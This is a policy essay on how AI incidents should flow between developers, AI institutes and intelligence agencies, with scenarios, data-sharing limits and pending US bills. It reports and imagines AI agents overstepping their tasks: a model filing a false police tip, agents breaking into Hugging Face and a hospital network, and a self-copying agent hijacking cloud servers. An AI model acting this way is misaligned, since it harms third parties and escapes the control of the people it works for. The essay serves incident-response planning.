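| Period | Length | Cause of the delay | Would a link between an AI institute and an intelligence agency have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | About 58 days | OpenAI hadn't noticed | Very unlikely |
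| Mid-August to 10 September | About 26 days | OpenAI knew, but wanted to finish investigating | Perhaps, if it had a contact it trusted |
| 10 to 11 September | 1 day | OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day | Yes |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, hadn't told the Signals Directorate | Yes |

The Signals Directorate learned of the breach after 89 days. A direct line from OpenAI would have cut the last five. If a trusted contact had also persuaded OpenAI to call on the day it found the breach, the Directorate would have known about 31 days sooner, which is roughly a third of the delay. During the other two-thirds, nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach.

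Close ties might have saved fewer than 31 days, because high-level contact did not produce a warning. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, and says that Altman didn't mention the breach. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A legal deadline would have dealt with that hesitation more reliably than a good relationship. Telling the Signals Directorate didn't speed everything up either, since Services Australia waited another week before asking OpenAI for details.

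Anthropic's delay involved a much smaller incident. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". On 9 October Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions, some on US government websites.

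Intelligence ties would have helped even less in Philadelphia. The warning had to reach local police, who needed only the text of the tip, the time it arrived and the fact that a machine had written it. Sending this through the NSA would have added a step and might have left a copy of a false murder tip in its files. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) responds to Anthropic's disclosures by calling for legislation and better monitoring by companies, which would address the causes of the delay.

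The Hugging Face attack is a better example for supporters of close ties. The FBI, which does both police and intelligence work, knew about the break-in before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. If the FBI had shown the traces to testers who knew how the leading models behave, the testers might have recognised an AI agent and told its developer to stop it. They would have needed the commands the agents ran, but not ongoing access to anybody's data.

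### An agent spreads across cloud servers

A faster incident would put more strain on these arrangements. Suppose a user tells an agent to find cheap computing power, and the agent starts breaking into rented servers and copying itself onto them. If every infected server infects one more each half hour, one infected server becomes 16 after two hours, 1,024 after five, and about a million after ten. The spread would slow as the agent ran out of vulnerable servers, but the first few hours would still matter most.

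How to stop the agent depends on where its model runs. Many agents are small programs that send requests to a model on its developer's computers, so the developer can disable every copy by closing the accounts they use. If the agent carries a downloadable model with it, the developer can't disable it this way, and cloud companies have to find and shut down the infected servers.

The times in this table, and in those for the next two scenarios, are rough judgments.

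| Who | What they need | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The accounts or access keys that the agent is using | Minutes |
| Cloud companies | Signs of infection, such as file names and network addresses | Minutes |
| The maker of the vulnerable software | How the agent gets in | An hour or two |
| CISA or the NCSC | Which essential services are in danger | Hours |
| The AI institute | The model, its instructions and its recent commands, to predict what it may try next | Hours |
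| An intelligence agency | The same technical traces, to check for a foreign state's involvement | Hours |

Nobody on this list needs bulk personal data. A cloud company can search its own customers' servers for signs of infection without handing their contents to the government. Even if the agent has copied a hospital's files, responders don't need to read them.

Engineers at private companies have to act first, and they can close an account without knowing who sent the agent. Waiting for a classified briefing would slow the response. The intelligence agency contributes later, when ministers have to decide whether they are dealing with a reckless user or a foreign government.

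### A hostile state steals a model

The theft of a model is a much stronger case for close ties. If foreign hackers steal a leading model's weights, they can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't switch it off. The developer might not notice the theft. An intelligence agency might learn of it first, perhaps by intercepting a message in which a foreign engineer boasts about the new model.

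The agency then has to find out whether the claim is true. If it can obtain some of the foreign model's answers, testers could give the original model the same questions and compare the wording, mistakes and scores. The institute may have the best people for this because it has tested the original. But the foreign answers would be secret, since revealing them could expose how the agency got them. The testers would therefore need clearances and a secure room, and both have to be in place before the theft.

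| Who | What they need | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Which systems the thieves reached, and whether they are still inside | Immediately |
| Counter-intelligence investigators | Access records for those systems, including employees' accounts | Hours |
| Cleared staff at the AI institute | Answers from the suspected copy | Days |
| The NSA or GCHQ | Earlier test results, especially from versions without safeguards | Days |
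| CISA, the NCSC and companies at risk | The kinds of flaw that the model can exploit | Days, and then for months |

This scenario satisfies the second, third and fourth premises. It relies less on the first, because the thieves may need weeks to put the model to use. Still, a warning before they finish copying it would be far more useful than one afterwards.

Investigators need personal data only about the people who could have accessed the stolen weights. They might need the access records of 50 employees, for example, to find out whether one of them helped the thieves. They have no reason to collect the chats of the model's millions of users. If the thieves stole those chats too, the developer has to warn the users, but it can do that using its own records.

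### A user seeks a biological weapon

Suppose that over several days someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium, make it resistant to antibiotics and release it in a crowded building. A filter flags the conversation. The user may be a terrorist, but could also be a student, a novelist or a safety researcher.

| Who | What they need | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's reviewers | The conversation and the account's recent history | Within an hour |
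| A specialist in biological weapons | The technical questions, without the user's name | Hours |
| Police or the FBI | The user's identity, location and relevant messages | Immediately, if the danger looks real |
| An intelligence agency | The name, so that it can check whether it already knows the person | Hours, when the police ask |
| Public health officials | The organism and where the person might release it | As soon as there is evidence that the person has it |
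| The AI institute | How the user got past the safeguards, without the name | Days |

The specialist is essential because an alarming question may be harmless, and a dull-sounding one about equipment may show that somebody is making progress. An institute could provide this specialist more easily than the NSA could. The New York Times reported that the British institute's staff include weapons inspectors and public health researchers.

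The response needs one user's data, and American law already allows the developer to call the authorities directly in an emergency. An agency would want bulk data only if its aim changed from responding to this user to finding the next one. It might then ask every developer for every alert about biology, and most of the people named in those alerts would be harmless. The emergency justifies sharing the first user's messages, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to see the others.

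Supporters of fusion might reply that one person could spread a plot across several companies, asking one chatbot about growing a bacterium and another about dispersing it, so that neither developer sees the whole plan. This is a real weakness in relying on each company separately, but a developer that already has a serious suspicion could ask the others about that person through the police. Combining everyone's records would catch some plots that such a request would miss, but it would mean searching the private conversations of a great many people.

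### Would a narrower channel do?

Most of these needs are for facts about a particular incident, which a government could obtain through a reporting rule. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a rule under which AI providers would define in advance which events count as incidents, then promptly notify a government agency when one happened. The proposal draws on American rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

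Britain is still deciding what incident reporting to require. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked ministers which reporting rules applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

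A similar rule covering Services Australia would have saved only about three days, because the agency didn't know about the breach until 11 September. OpenAI had known since mid-August, so a duty on the developer would have saved far more time. The Bill's coverage of government services is uncertain, since ministers have promised only an amendment committing them to review it. In October the Cabinet Office said it would look at how to identify and report near misses.

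The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would go further by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents and giving the government emergency powers to get information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. These powers would have their own dangers, but a minister could use them openly and answer to Parliament afterwards. Using them would also be quicker than asking an intelligence agency to persuade a company in private.

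Supporters of close ties can fairly object that a reporting rule moves information from companies to the government, while responding to the stolen model would require an agency to share secrets with the institute. A few cleared testers who regularly practise with the agency could receive those secrets. They would need to know the agency's people and rules well, but the institute and the agency wouldn't need access to each other's databases.

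### Are civilian responders better placed?

In the United States, CISA already helps civilian organisations defend their networks. A power company attacked by a runaway AI agent needs someone to explain which machines to disconnect, and it may be more willing to show its systems to a cyber-defence agency than to an intelligence agency. CISA's staff can hold security clearances, so a civilian responder can still have access to secret information.

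The White House seems to have given CISA little part in its newest plans. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the task force led by the director of national intelligence, although the task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure. CISA did help write the October guidance, so it still has some role in preparing for incidents.

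This objection applies less well to Britain, where the NCSC provides much of the same public service from inside GCHQ. The British plan to pair the NCSC with the AI institute therefore creates an intelligence link even if nobody wants secret information. But that link can begin with technical advice and joint exercises, which the three scenarios most often require.

### Could the link cost the institute trust?

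An institute that loses companies' trust may receive less information in a crisis. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute can no longer count on developers' goodwill. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and restoring access took 17 days.

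This episode shows how fragile the institute's access is, but not that its intelligence ties were to blame. Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked with the NSA, so they don't object to intelligence agencies in principle. A developer is more likely to worry about what happens to a particular file. If its lawyers think an incident log could help an agency spy or attack, they may want to redact it before anyone sends it, which takes time. In the case of the runaway agent, a two-hour delay would have let the number of infected servers grow from 16 to 256.

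Foreign partners may have similar doubts. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. A government outside Britain's intelligence alliances might hesitate to share details of an attack on its health service with an institute that could pass them to GCHQ. Close allies such as the United States and Australia might be more willing to share secrets with an institute that had cleared staff and secure rooms, so a link could improve cooperation with them while harming it elsewhere.

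Public trust is harder to measure. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory in 2025. This shows that such ties worry some campaigners, but it doesn't show how the wider public feels. After the Hugging Face attack, ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) called for an investigation supported by independent auditors, and for clear rules on disclosing incidents. People will have more reason to believe an institute that tells them their medical records are safe after the next attack if somebody outside the intelligence agencies can check.

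## Limits that could make a close link acceptable

Most of the cooperation needed in an AI emergency could go through a few security-cleared testers who practise with an intelligence agency. But even a limited link can expand, and its staff will feel the most pressure to share too much right after something goes wrong. A government therefore has to set the limits when it creates the link, before any crisis.

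### Limits on what the agency receives

A legal purpose limit lists what the institute may use information for and forbids every other use. It guards against mission creep because any new use needs the legislature's approval. The limit fails if its wording is vague, since "national security" would permit almost any transfer, while "finding out how an AI system entered a computer network, and stopping it" would permit few. A frightened legislature can also suspend the limit, as Congress did in March 1942 when it lifted the legal confidentiality of census answers for the war effort. The next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

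Removing personal data before a transfer protects people even if the recipient later breaks the rules, because the recipient can't misuse data it never received. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, unless the report describes an accident or a crime. An AI institute could do the same with information from developers before passing it to an intelligence agency, though its staff might still miss an identifying detail or send the whole file in a hurry.

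The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets a weaker rule of this kind for companies that send the US government technical signs of a cyberattack. They must remove personal information unrelated to the threat, but only if they know it is there. The Act has needed repeated extensions, and a long-term renewal was still stalled in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

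Because removal is never perfect, the recipient should also be barred from using the data for other purposes. An agency that received a log to find a software flaw could not then use it to choose whom to watch. In Britain, Parliament would have to override section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act, which allows such reuse. The ban would be hard to enforce because an analyst can't forget a name and may later find other grounds for watching the same person. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intelligence intercepts and told investigators to hide where the tips had come from. A partial remedy is to make the agency tell any judge who considers a warrant how it first learned of the suspect.

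Another limit is to have information flow mainly from the agency to the institute. The agency sends warnings and secret reports, and the institute sends back technical findings. This suits cases where a model has been stolen, because the agency holds the crucial evidence, and it keeps the institute from collecting information for the agency. The limit also has to cover the agency's questions, since answering them can require collecting information. If the agency asks whether any developer has seen a user ask about a certain water valve, somebody has to search people's chats to answer.

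Emergencies will sometimes justify more access, which should expire automatically. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, has timing rules that could be used here, although it covers orders to suspend or restrict a dangerous AI model rather than access to data. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the commerce secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. Such limits fail when renewal becomes routine, as it has with the national emergency over Iran, which presidents have been renewing since 1979.

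### Limits on who decides and who can check

A separate chain of command, in which the institute's director answers to a civilian minister and decides what to test, whom to hire and what to publish, helps protect the institute against capture. The reviewers who examined the Dual_EC failure in 2014 wanted NIST to have this kind of independence from the NSA. Formal separation doesn't guarantee independence, though. If a seconded analyst's next promotion depends on a manager at GCHQ, that manager has some influence over the analyst's reports. To reduce that influence, the institute could write the analyst's appraisals itself and cap the number of secondees. It would have less defence against a president or prime minister, who can instruct both the institute and the agency.

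Under publication by default, the institute releases each finding by a fixed date unless an official signs a written reason for withholding a particular part. This makes it easier to notice when the institute's work drifts towards one subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar rule for developers' safety reports. Developers could remove passages to protect trade secrets or national security, but would have to describe and justify each cut, keep the missing text for five years and send the regulator a full copy. An exception for national security can still make the rule ineffective unless someone independent reads a sample of what officials withheld.

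An outside body should also check the access records, which show who opened which file, when and why. These records may reveal misuse that the victim could never discover, such as an analyst looking up a neighbour. But they won't show what colleagues tell each other in conversation. The outside body can also lose its members, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be harder to disable, because the president can't dismiss its head.

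People whose data reached an agency should eventually be told and be able to get mistakes corrected. This matters most to those whom a filter has wrongly flagged. One partial model is the Data Protection Review Court, which President Biden created in 2022 to hear complaints about American surveillance from people in Europe and other approved countries. Complainants don't have to prove that an agency collected their data, a requirement that has defeated many ordinary lawsuits. But they all get the same reply, that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy, and they never learn which. An agency could also avoid notifying people by postponing notice indefinitely, so a judge should have to approve each delay.

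Removal deserves more effort than the other limits, because they depend on people obeying a rule or on someone catching them when they don't.

### An AI agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose a developer calls an AI institute at 9 a.m. to report that one of its agents got into a hospital's network overnight. A user had asked the agent to compare the prices of medical scanners. The agent found and exploited a flaw in the hospital's booking software, then opened 140 patient records. The institute could divide the information as follows.

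| Field | What it contains here | Does the agency get it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release that the agent was using | Yes |
| Method of entry | A flaw in the booking system's login page | Yes |
| Affected software | The booking program's name and version | Yes |
| Times | Entry at 01:10, last activity at 03:40 | Yes |
| User identity | Name, payment details and internet address | No; the developer keeps it |
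| Prompts | The request for prices and any later instructions | No; the developer keeps them and shows the institute what it needs |
| Patient records | The 140 files | No; the hospital keeps them |

The first four fields let the agency look for a match with known foreign hackers and let cyber-defence staff warn other hospitals that use the same software. The software's maker and the hospital need those fields just as quickly.

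Even these fields need a quick check for identifying details. If the agent had used a nurse's password, the method of entry would include the nurse's username, which the institute could replace with "a valid staff account". Someone who knew when a patient arrived might be able to identify that patient from the exact minute the agent opened their record, so the institute sends only the start and end times of the break-in.

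The agency will want to know whether the user ordered the attack. The institute can read the relevant prompts and reply that the user asked for prices and never mentioned breaking in. The withheld patient records might also contain a clue, because if many of the 140 patients were soldiers, somebody might have been using the agent to spy. The hospital can check this itself and report, for example, that 60 of the patients were serving soldiers, without naming them.

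That answer would give the agency a good reason to ask who the user was. The institute should have no power to grant that request, because its staff work with the agency every week. Ideally, it would never have had the user's name. The agency would instead take its evidence to a judge and serve any order on the developer. The institute's director could approve a written request for prompts the institute has seen, but only if a commissioner independent of both bodies agreed.

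An emergency needs a faster rule. If the agent were still in the network and interfering with drug pumps, the institute's duty officer could release whatever would help stop it, recording the reason. The commissioner would review that decision within 72 hours. If the commissioner disagreed, the agency would have to delete the material.

A workable schedule might give the agency 30 days to delete anything it received beyond the four technical fields, unless a judge extended the time. The institute would delete its extracts from the prompts 90 days after the software's maker repaired the flaw. Both could keep the four technical fields, because other defenders may need them for years and they contain no personal data once the institute has checked them. The NSA's procedures generally allow it to keep data for five years, so a law would have to override them to impose these shorter periods.

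Deletion also has to cover copies, analysts' notes and reports that quote the material. Removing information from a trained AI model is very hard, so the agency should not train models on the material. The hospital would tell the patients what had happened. If the agency had obtained the user's name, the user would learn of it once the investigation ended.

### Four ways to organise the link

These limits would work better in some organisations than in others. The entries below are judgments, based partly on existing arrangements in Britain and the United States.

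| Design | Speed | Expertise | Privacy | Public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute with a small cleared unit | Fast for accidents; slower when it needs an agency's secrets | Strong on AI models; borrows knowledge of foreign hackers | Good, if the unit receives little personal data | Good, except for the unit's own work |
| Public-facing body inside an intelligence agency | Fast, since secret warnings have less far to travel | Strong on cyberattacks; less so on biology or discrimination | Depends on barriers within the agency | Mixed: it can publish advice, but may not have to answer requests for records |
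| Agency in the lead, with civilian advice | Fast against a hostile state; may be slow to warn the public | Strong on hacking; uneven elsewhere | Weakest, since data arrives under intelligence rules | Poor |
| Regulator set up by statute | Slow to set up; fast afterwards if the law sets deadlines | Has to recruit it | Good, if the statute limits what it collects and shares | Best, with public rules and appeals to a court |

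The NCSC is the obvious example of the second design, and Executive Order 14409 comes close to the third for assessing models' hacking ability. An agency-led system makes most sense when a foreign government is the main danger, and much less in the hospital case, where the developer, the hospital and a software company are the first to act.

A civilian institute with a small cleared unit is the easiest to justify now, because a government can create one without waiting for new powers. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds proposed a similar division of work in October. They want CAISI to lead on safety standards while the NSA and other bodies help develop standards and test facilities for defensive tools (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

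The institute's weakness is that it can't compel companies to disclose information. A regulator can, but it would collect more information, so it would need stronger privacy rules as well as enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would then depend on CAISI's capacity, which its small budget limits. The best long-run arrangement is probably a regulator that receives the incident reports and a small cleared unit that talks to the agency, with the hospital rules governing what passes between them.

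### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of this information never needs to leave the developer. To measure a safety filter's false alarms, for example, an independent evaluator could read the alerts at the company and give the institute only the error rate, so an NSA specialist would have no list of account numbers to copy.

Companies have begun to allow something like this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though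 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Johnson reports that nondisclosure agreements also stop METR's researchers from discussing some of what they learned. Even a legal right doesn't ensure independence. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had deferred too much to the banks they supervised.

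Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other signatories argued in a letter to the Senate that ARI published in September that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. They wanted audits to be mandatory and independent. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) made a similar case that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

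Embedded evaluators would also need a rule about what they may tell an intelligence agency. The Privacy Act doesn't bind a nonprofit, and an agency could learn a lot by questioning an evaluator who has read a developer's logs for a year.

### What the three bills would change

By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That would put a civilian department in charge of powers that the White House now exercises informally. None would override stronger state laws.

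The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The bill relies on independent verification organisations to assess the developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

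The July text requires a developer to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The hospital break-in would probably count as loss of control of the model, but the bill doesn't define that term. If the user had ordered the attack, the developer might not have to report it unless it caused enormous harm. Definitions like this can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

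The report need only give the date, why the incident is critical, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, none of which requires a name. But the regulator could demand more by rule, and the reporting section doesn't stop a developer from attaching an unedited log. Once a report arrives, the regulator must guard it against unauthorised access and show it only to staff with "a specific need to know". The yearly report to Congress must contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

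The reporting section doesn't mention intelligence agencies either, which leaves several ways for information to reach them. The regulator might decide that an NSA specialist needs to know what a report contains. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, and that agency could be the FBI, which also does intelligence work. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defended this idea in an earlier draft on the grounds that the federal government should not be a "single point of failure" in enforcement. The argument is sound, but information can spread from every additional office that holds a log.

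Other parts of the July text would restrain the agencies. Federal bodies could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. The NSA could not impose such a restriction itself, though a company might still agree to a private request. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and in court, and Congress would receive a copy. But the bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an agency's own lawful use of a model for hacking would not count.

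The bill is weaker on public scrutiny. It would exempt the verifiers' assessment reports from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). It also specifies little about the regulator, except that it is an under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints. This lack of detail is the main criticism in the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. An official who owes the job to the commerce secretary may find it hard to refuse a request that the White House supports.

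Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would use independent verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act. A licence gives the government much more influence over a developer than a voluntary test does. A developer waiting for approval would find it hard to refuse a request for its logs, even one prompted by an intelligence agency. A licensing law therefore needs to state what the regulator can't ask for.

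The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors are Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but doesn't mention personal data or intelligence agencies.

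The SAFE bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have more authority than METR's staff, but they could also see user data at its source and take it back to a government office. The bill would therefore do the most to make testing independent, but it would also most need a rule on personal data. Its sponsors could still add one, since the bill is a discussion draft and Beyer asked for comments in November. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

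Hashim and colleagues mention no limit on sharing information with intelligence agencies in any of the three bills, but their comparison is short and could easily have left one out. A brief clause would suffice to keep personal data out of incident reports unless a judge or an emergency required including it, and to forbid agencies to use a report for anything except the incident.

### Why an executive order is a weaker limit

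The White House could adopt most of these safeguards immediately, without Congress. But a president can easily cancel an executive order, and Trump replaced Biden's rules on AI in national security with a single memorandum. Orders also usually state that nobody can sue to enforce them. In the case of NSPM-11, that leaves the agencies to police themselves, as Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out. Nor can an order create a new crime or let a court hear new kinds of case. The Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive branch, and a president could close it without a vote.

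A president may even be able to abandon an order in secret. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed that, according to a classified Justice Department opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and doesn't have to issue a new one. Whitehouse was worried about Executive Order 12333, which still supplies many of the rules for what the NSA may do with a file that a civilian colleague hands over. If the government still accepts that reasoning, a strict order on AI incident data could stop applying without the public knowing.

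Until Congress acts, developers can write some limits into their agreements with an institute, such as a ban on passing logs to anyone else without permission. The institute has some reason to comply, because a developer can stop sharing if it breaks the agreement. Such agreements would help less in Britain, where section 19 overrides duties of confidence.

Statutes can also fail. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that FISA required. The public learned of it in December 2005. In 2008 Congress authorised a version of the surveillance, now known as Section 702, and gave legal immunity to the telephone companies that had helped. FISA had not stopped the president, but members of Congress had to vote in public on whether to change it. If an executive order had been the only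 limit, the president could have waived it in secret, without a vote in Congress.
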